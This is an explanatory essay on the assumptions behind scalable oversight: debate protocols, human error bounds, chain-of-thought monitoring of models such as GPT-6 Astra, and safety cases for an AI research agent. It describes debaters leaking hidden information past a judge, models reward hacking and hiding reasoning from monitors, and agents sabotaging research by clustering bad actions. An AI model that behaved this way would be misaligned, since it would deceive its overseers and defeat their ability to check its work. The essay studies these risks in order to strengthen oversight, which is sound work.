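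Half is a weak guarantee, and Ryan Greenblatt argued in the comments that the game could make things worse, because the challenger can also label harmless outputs evil. If the model is well behaved by default, the challenger will choose classifiers that punish good behaviour, which pushes the model towards bad outputs part of the time. A respondent in the thread answered that few classifiers relate to safety, and that the game mainly makes it hard to pursue the same hidden aim across many tasks. The respondent conceded that preventing all bad outputs would require a very strong assumption, which probably fails for hidden flaws in code.

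Greenblatt preferred to train the model to stay close to how a capable person would continue the same work. This discourages strange outputs directly, but it requires fresh samples of human work and limits the model to roughly human ability. Nobody has yet shown that either method works. UK AISI adds that a model could hide how many good answers it can find, so the overseer would restrict its choices too little.

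### What a correct debate can reveal

Holland and colleagues study the same freedom in debate, where many arguments may support a true claim. In their example, the debate is over whether a bridge is unsafe. The prover also wants to convey that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although the debate is not about the cause. It can win by choosing evidence that supports the claim under debate and also points to poor maintenance.

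Their model gives the prover two objectives. The task objective is to win the debate. The latent objective is to reveal a hidden hypothesis *Q*, and they measure it by the mutual information

*I*(*Q*; transcript | input),

which is the number of bits that the messages the verifier sees reveal about *Q* beyond what the input already reveals.

They apply the model to doubly-efficient debate with predicted probabilities. At each of *T* rounds, the prover estimates a probability, then raises it by Δ if *Q* is true or lowers it by Δ if *Q* is false. With the published constants and a Lipschitz constant *K* of 1, any shift below 1/2,400 has almost no effect on the result. If an argument should win 90% of the time, a prover that adds such shifts wins between 88.7% and 91.3% of the time against an honest opponent. The information the shifts reveal about *Q* grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*,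 until it reaches a fixed share of all there is to reveal.

For a shift of 1/2,400, Δ²*T* reaches 1 after about 5.8 million rounds, so this channel is very slow and probably not the most worrying one. A debater that writes in ordinary language could reveal far more per round by choosing which facts to mention and in what order, and the theorem does not measure this.

As a partial fix, Holland and colleagues let the opponent object when the prover's errors over the last *W* rounds lean consistently in one direction. With *W* = 10,000, this catches steady shifts of 1/15,000 or more. A prover that makes such shifts wins at most one time in 150, while an honest prover with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. But a prover could shift up in odd rounds and down in even rounds when *Q* is true, and do the reverse when it is false. The errors would average close to zero, but the pattern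 would still reveal whether *Q* is true.

A full guarantee would also require the transcript to be statistically independent, given the input, of every hypothesis the prover might want to convey. This condition is very demanding, yet it still ignores some of what the judge can learn, because it treats everything the input determines as already known, even if the judge could never work it out. Suppose the prover has to find one faulty record in a huge archive that has three faulty records in one half and one in the other. If it searches at random and reports the first fault it finds, that record comes from the worse half three times in four. A judge who cannot read the archive has gained evidence about which half is worse, but the formula gives zero because the archive determines which half that is.

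An honest search produced that leak, so it might be more useful to require that the judge learn no more from the transcript than she would from an honest prover's.

### People who make the same mistake every time

Systematic mistakes do not average out the way random ones tend to. Carro and colleagues built their debate experiment around one source of systematic mistakes, a misconception that can affect a judge's answers to many questions. For each of ten technologies, they wrote a true and a false general belief, then ten pairs of more specific statements. They designed these so that anyone who held the false belief would be more likely to accept the specific false statements. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn, in *Confirmation Bias*, that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

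*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, proposes to assume only that people are usually right on familiar questions. Formally, people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a known distribution μ, such as the questions they normally receive. The overseer does not have to know which questions people get wrong.

The protocol uses this assumption by letting the challenger choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ and rewrite the human answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the prover can win exactly when its argument survives every such rewriting. The set is too large to write down, so the post suggests using a saved copy of the challenger. The verifier asks the copy whether it rejects a given question, restoring it to its saved state each time, and samples ordinary questions to check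 that it does not reject too many. The copy would have to work out most of its strategy before the debate starts, which may be too hard.

The assumption guarantees little about lawyers' accuracy on the questions that arise in a debate. Suppose lawyers are wrong on 1% of a million ordinary questions. Trained debaters could steer towards those 10,000 questions, or towards strange ones that rarely occur in practice, and the lawyers might then be wrong most of the time. The overseer can see which questions the debaters ask, but she cannot tell from this whether the lawyers' answers are right.

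Allowing the challenger to rewrite answers protects against this, but may give the challenger too much power. One commenter pointed out that the answers relevant to any particular question may be a tiny fraction of μ. The 200 questions about one contract are 0.02% of a million, so the challenger could rewrite all their answers and stay well under a 1% limit. The prover could then never win an argument about the contract. The protocol would be sound but useless unless the rules stopped the challenger from concentrating its rejections on the case at hand.

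The value of ε is also hard to establish when nobody has the right answers. The thread offers two suggestions. For some questions, a larger team with more time could produce better answers, which would give a rough estimate of the error rate. Otherwise, the developer could raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then reduce it slightly. That would find the largest error rate at which the system is still useful, but people may actually make mistakes more often than that.

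A few misjudgements can also cause many more mistakes in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that must learn from a judge's verdicts how she decides. It constructs tasks on which the best deterministic learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a reliable judge, but at least on the order of *d* × *k* if the judge's verdict is wrong in *k* rounds. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels cause only about *k* extra mistakes in the long run. With *d* = 20, ten misjudged debates could cause roughly 200 wrong answers. These are worst-case tasks, so the effect may be smaller in typical training.

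### A review by someone who makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues give the human's mistakes a term of their own. In each round, the reviewer carries out one check. Let *q* be an upper bound on the chance that a false claim passes when she does the check correctly, and let *c* be a lower bound on the chance that she does it correctly. If a botched check always passed, a false claim would pass the round with probability at most

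q̄ = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The reviewer keeps a running total that starts at 1. She multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check and accepts the claim when the total reaches 1/δ. If any check fails before then, she rejects the claim. The probability that she ever accepts a false claim is at most δ, however the model adapts its answers.

Suppose a conference schedule fails one of its 100 requirements. A check of a randomly chosen requirement then passes with probability *q* = 0.99. If the organiser does only 90% of checks correctly, this rises to q̄ = 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991. For δ = 5%, she needs 332 passed checks, more than three times the number of requirements.

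Her mistakes can also make her reject good schedules. Even if the model always answers adequately, the guaranteed chance of accepting a conflict-free schedule is only *c* raised to the power of the number of checks. With *c* = 0.9 and 332 checks, that is practically zero. To guarantee a 90% chance of acceptance, she could make at most about one mistake in 2,800 checks. The bound is pessimistic because it treats every mistake on a good schedule as a possible rejection, but it shows why a longer review is not always better. The limit on false acceptances sets a minimum number of checks, and the limit on false rejections sets a maximum. If the minimum is larger than the maximum, these bounds cannot justify a review of any length.

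Small checks work best when each one has a good chance of exposing an error. To check a claimed product of two large matrices, a reviewer can multiply both sides by a random vector, which exposes an error at least half the time. In a worked example by Zhang and colleagues, a reviewer who multiplies the matrices directly might make a mistake in the long calculation, and the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2%. Five random checks with the same total effort lower that bound to 3.3%. Zhang and colleagues assumed the reviewer's error rates and did not test the method on people.

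Nobody can supply *q* for a negotiation strategy, because no list of requirements exists that every bad strategy must violate. Zhang and colleagues exclude preferences, creative work and contested judgements from their guarantees for this reason. Even where *q* is known, *c* must hold for every way the model might present its answer, including truthful answers laid out so confusingly that the reviewer makes more mistakes. An average success rate from a trial with reviewers would not establish this.

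### Are these theorems still useful?

UK AISI defends formal work by comparing it with information theory, which became much easier to study once it had a precise concept of entropy. It suspects that similar concepts could make some problems in AI security approachable. Research on debate gives this some support. Experiments with people revealed obfuscated arguments, and theorists then identified stability as a condition under which a protocol can resist them. Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound that gives designers a reason to avoid protocols that treat human judgement as a black box. A protocol that fails on decision problems is unlikely to do better on vaguer ones.

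Critics reply that the theorems leave out the hardest part. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, judging whether an advanced AI system is safe is itself a fuzzy task. Researchers cannot directly observe whether the system would do serious harm, so they measure substitutes, such as its answers to honesty tests, and then judge how much the results show. In most sciences, later experiments expose errors in such judgements, but AI developers might deploy a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake.

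Lechner and colleagues object to the focus on computing power. They expect AI systems to surpass people mainly by learning facts about the world that people have not learned. Most debate theory assumes that the debaters already know how the judge decides. Lechner and colleagues show that when debaters have to learn this, there are tasks that competing debaters never learn but cooperating debaters learn after a constant number of mistakes. However, the guarantees for debate depend on the debaters opposing each other, and cooperation removes that opposition.

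The criticism is strongest for advice and plans, where a theorem can cover only the factual claims in the answer. A debate could establish that the negotiation strategy uses the right delivery figures and describes French law correctly. The firm would still need the client to say how much risk is acceptable, and a lawyer to notice what the strategy leaves out.

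## Assumptions stated in words: readable reasoning and safety cases

Many of the assumptions that developers rely on every day are stated only in words, unlike the mathematical assumptions behind theorems about debate and interactive proofs. One of the most important is that people can tell what a model is doing or planning by reading its chain of thought. This claim is too vague to prove or refute, but an overseer can split it into narrower claims and look for evidence on each.

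### What a monitor's silence depends on

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of harmful intent. Other software can then block the model's action, or a person can review it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends using such monitors in addition to other safety methods and warns that they will miss some misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

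Suppose the law firm's monitor reads the reasoning behind a draft contract and flags nothing. This is good evidence that the model didn't plan any harm only if four premises hold:

- planning the harm would require written steps;
- the steps the model writes reflect what drives its answer;
- the monitor can understand them;
- training has not rewarded the model for hiding them.

### Do hard tasks require written steps?

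The argument that they do is based on how the transformer works, the type of network behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer produces each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. Later tokens can use what the model computed for earlier ones, but only in layers above the one where it was computed. To bring a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, the model has to write a token and read it again. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought. For example, if a model has 100 layers and each can do one step, a calculation with 10,000 dependent steps takes about 100 written tokens.

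*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites supporting experiments by Emmons and colleagues (2025), which show that when a task is hard enough, models need the chain of thought to compute the answer and are therefore forced to reveal their reasoning.

This protects the overseer only against harms that require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks require it, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they treat the question as open. An AI could probably slip one ruinous clause into a contract without long reasoning, so this argument helps the law firm much less than it helps a developer worried about a long, covert sabotage campaign.

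The premise also depends on the architecture. A looped transformer passes information through the same layers several times before writing each token. Four passes through 100 layers allow 400 steps per token, so the 10,000-step calculation needs only about 25 tokens. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra. Several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because they expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

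Developers can test this premise by preventing a model from writing any reasoning and measuring what it can still do. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists such tests among what a developer would need before basing a safety case on readable reasoning. The tests would have to show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe within a single forward pass (one run through its layers).

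### Do the steps reflect what drives the answer?

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Chains of thought often leave things out, so full faithfulness is too much to assume. Monitoring can work under the weaker assumption that enough of any harmful plan appears in the text for a monitor to detect it.

Korbak and colleagues point out that developers who train reasoning models with reinforcement learning usually reward only the final answer. An intention that would lower the model's reward if it appeared in the answer can therefore still appear in the reasoning. Models that exploited flaws in their training have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning before doing so.

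It is unclear whether those models needed to write such things or just tended to. A tendency is a much weaker basis for a safety argument, because it could disappear if a model learned that someone was reading, or if developers began to penalise long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a task doesn't require written steps, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but is not strong evidence of safety by itself.

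One test is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. If an engineer repeatedly rewrites the paragraph in which the drafting model weighs a liability clause, and the model still writes the same clause each time, that paragraph probably had little effect on the result.

### Can a reader understand them?

Models learn to write from human text, so by default they use words in their reasoning much as people do. But training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep that reasoning readable, and in earlier research language models trained this way sometimes drifted away from legible English. Korbak and colleagues expect this risk to grow as developers use more computing power for this kind of training.

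*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes two measures that any capable language model can apply with a fixed prompt. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Both take little enough compute to track throughout training. But they are only proxies for monitorability, because a model could write a clear and complete argument for its answer while pursuing an aim it never mentions. The language model that scores the text may also rate reasoning as legible when a person could not follow it.

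### Has training rewarded hiding?

If a grader marks down reasoning that mentions cheating, a model can raise its score by cheating less or by mentioning it less. Most concern about training pressure comes from this ambiguity. Korbak and colleagues also describe indirect forms of this pressure. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to make its answers look good may make its reasoning look good too. And if engineers read chains of thought to find and fix weaknesses in their training environments, the weaknesses that remain will tend to be those that models exploited without saying so.

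This is the easiest of the four premises to check, at least for the developer, because records show whether a grader saw the reasoning. Developers can still get it wrong. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post in an online community, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several released GPT-5 models, against its own policy, and had found no clear evidence of harm. An outside tester would have had no obvious way to discover the mistake.

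A strict ban on grading the reasoning might also rule out training that improves safety. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that some forms of training on the reasoning itself could make models substantially safer. If so, a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability.

### Monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its own chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Sol scored 16.1% for this control and Astra 60.9%. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting lower monitorability at most output lengths.

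OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. That conclusion rests largely on tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it mainly concerns Astra's ability to evade monitoring rather than its tendency to do so. OpenAI also saw no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. It infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, where the argument from necessity already gave no protection.

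OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Some of that drop could come from weaker detection if the flags depended partly on what the models wrote. The overview does not separate this effect from an actual decrease in misbehaviour.

When a model becomes less monitorable, an overseer can conclude less from a clean record. If a monitor catches only half of the misbehaviour, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour that is twice as high. Even this limit assumes that the monitor catches the same share in use as it did in tests, but a model that controls what it writes could hide its reasoning in the cases that matter most.

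By December, OpenAI was proposing that the pace of AI development should depend partly on monitorability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the company wants developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes a set capability threshold. It wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow.

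### A safety case built on debate

Readable reasoning is one of many assumptions a developer might rely on. A safety case records them all and shows what each one supports. In the usual notation, called claims, arguments and evidence, the author starts from a top claim, such as "this system will not cause unacceptable outcomes", and breaks it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. The author also lists defeaters, which are statements that would undermine part of the case if true.

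Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It runs for about 12 hours on a question that would take people one or two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked data or false results. The argument that the agent won't do this depends on four claims.

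The first is that training has taught the models to play the debate game well. A proof would show that good players can exist with a realistic amount of compute, and flattening returns from training would show that learning has converged, but neither would show that it has converged on good play. To show that, the developer also needs evidence that the models are not exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to get this evidence robustly.

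The second claim is that good play in the debate produces correct answers. Since nobody can check the answers directly, the sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure called *M*, which would expand every possible argument and counterargument and ask a simulated human judge about each. *M* would take far too much computation to run. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as *M* and that *M* is usually right. Showing that they match requires a protocol that prevents obfuscated arguments from succeeding. Showing that *M* is right requires judges with few systematic errors, an accurate simulation of those judges, and answers that stay the same when the inputs change slightly. It also requires that the correct answers can be argued for step by step, but experienced researchers often know that a project is unpromising without being able to defend the judgement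 this way. A false claim could also be accepted if a debater used the same term in different senses in different branches of the argument, because each judge sees only one branch.

The third claim is that the models keep behaving this way in use, and the fourth is that the mistakes they still make cannot add up to a disaster.

### Why the sketch needs continued training and low stakes

A model might answer honestly in training but dishonestly once it is in use, either because the questions are different or because it was only pretending to be honest. The sketch deals with this by never ending the training. The developer keeps using debates to evaluate every answer and action, and updates the model every *k* decisions with the same rewards as before.

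This corrects bad behaviour only after it has happened, so the damage before the next update must be tolerable. Let ρ be the most damage one decision can do. If ρ is $1,000 and updates come every *k* = 100 decisions, a model that starts behaving badly can do up to $100,000 of damage before training begins to correct it. If a single decision could release the model's weights to a thief, the next update would come too late. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the case to low-stakes settings, where ρ*k* is small compared with the total value at stake.

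Over *T* decisions, the total loss compared with an aligned system is then at most of the order of

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*,

where ε′ is the share of mistakes that remains even when the models play the game well. The first part grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision from this source shrinks over time. The second part does not shrink per decision, because debate rewards those mistakes or fails to notice them.

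The fourth claim also depends on how errors cluster. Suppose the agent takes 500 actions per run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage would take 20 bad actions in one run. An average run has five bad actions, and if errors occur independently, the chance of 20 or more is less than one in a million. But a scheming agent could behave perfectly in three runs out of four and take 20 bad actions in the fourth, and its average would still be 1%. So the error rate alone guarantees only that sabotage happens in at most a quarter of runs. To guarantee at most one run in 1,000, the error rate would have to be 0.004%, unless an update interrupted the agent partway through.

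The last two claims fail in high-stakes settings, and Buhl and colleagues offer only early ideas for fixing them. One idea is to have debates evaluate many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them.

### Blank boxes as research problems

Buhl and colleagues left the evidence box blank wherever they had no evidence for a claim in the sketch. They turned these gaps into a list of open problems, which formed the basis of the alignment part of the AI Security Institute's research agenda. Researchers have since worked on several of these problems. The debate protocol described in the sketch as "forthcoming" became prover-estimator debate. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues worried about errors that are harmless individually but harmful together, and Pfau and Irving's unexploitable search addresses that problem. Buhl and colleagues also called for models that deliberately hack their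 own exploration, to be used for testing countermeasures, and Jang and colleagues later trained some.

None of this has supplied the missing support for the exploration and stability parts of the argument. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

### Measured, argued or accepted

A reader of a safety case needs to know what kind of support each assumption has. Buhl and colleagues' entries fit easily under the labels below, though the labels are not theirs.

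| Assumption in the sketch | Status | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Training has settled | Measured | Returns from further training are diminishing |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Partly measurable | Trial debates on questions with known answers |
| Good players can exist at realistic cost | Argued | A mathematical proof |
| Sabotage takes many bad actions | Argued | Analysis of how an agent could do it |
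| Exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong | Accepted | "Mostly a hunch", with the evidence box blank |
| Small errors in the inputs rarely change the answer | Accepted | Evidence box blank |
| The model cannot manipulate its own training | Accepted | The case excludes extremely superhuman systems |

The labels matter because the three kinds of assumption fail in different ways. Measurements go out of date, so any safety case that relied on the monitorability of GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed new ones for Astra. It also matters who did the measuring. OpenAI has published figures for how well its models predict text and proposes to use this measure to set capability thresholds, but InfoCom reports that the figures come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them.

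An argument can contain a mistake. The first version of the theorem behind prover-estimator debate went uncorrected for about 13 months, and a safety case written in that time would have listed the theorem as proven.

An accepted assumption has no supporting evidence that could go out of date, so the case should state who accepted it and what would make them reconsider. Accepted assumptions also limit what an overall probability means. If a developer is 90% sure of each of the four main claims, the chance that all four hold is at least 60%, or about 66% if they are independent. Nobody can calculate such a figure for an assumption accepted without evidence, so the developer can only report a probability that is conditional on the accepted assumptions being true.

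The premises behind readable reasoning divide in the same way. Developers can measure how much a model does without writing out its reasoning, and they can check training records to see whether graders saw that reasoning. The argument that the worst harms require long reasoning has some support. For now, overseers assume that a model hides no more in use than it does under test.

### What developers' frameworks state

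Since 2024, large AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how the companies identify and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria include whether a company states the key assumptions its evidence of safety depends on.

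Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and without such a limit it is hard to tell how badly an assumption could fail before the company had to act. For loss of control over AI systems, most companies described open research questions instead of specific safeguards. They also used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development.

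The scores measure companies' written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues note may not match what the companies do. They assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. California law may also discourage precise commitments. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, so a company that states an exact condition takes on a risk it could avoid by being vague.

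### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

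Several of the proposed safeguards protect assumptions that testing and monitoring depend on. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) reports that automated graders should not have access to a model's reasoning. Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and should set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further work. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company.

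The proposal also lets others challenge the case. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague who did not help write the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The company also needs a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

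In November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted whether the guidelines would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would put the company far ahead of current practice.

### Does a written list give false comfort?

A safety case can look thorough and still be wrong, and its thoroughness may make people less careful. This has happened in other industries. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those who prepared it assumed from the start that a plane with such a long record must be safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan,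 2026), written by people who work on safety-critical systems, criticises safety cases for AI alignment for departing from the methods that established industries developed.

AI developers have an additional problem, because whoever writes the safety case usually wants to release the model. The list of assumptions will leave out any that the writer never thought of or preferred not to mention. The debate sketch includes a claim that all the important problems with *M* have been identified, and the proposed support is that enough people have tried to find others. That is probably the best support available, but it can't rule out a problem that nobody thought of.

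Defenders of safety cases can reply that the assumptions exist whether or not anyone writes them down. A developer who releases a model after a clean monitoring record has assumed that the model's reasoning is readable. Writing that assumption down lets other people challenge it. It can also lower readers' confidence, as the blank boxes in the debate sketch do.

This reply is convincing only when a failed assumption changes what the developer does. The Nimrod had a safety case, but nobody with the power to ground the aircraft was trying to refute it. A dissent report, a veto and a plan to pause would give an AI safety case some of what the Nimrod's lacked, although in OpenAI's proposal everyone with these powers works for the company.

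Outside assessors could supply some of the missing independence. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which is placing a team of six inside the company for four months. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that the assessors do not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. But Apollo's published reports are to list the questions it could not assess, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.
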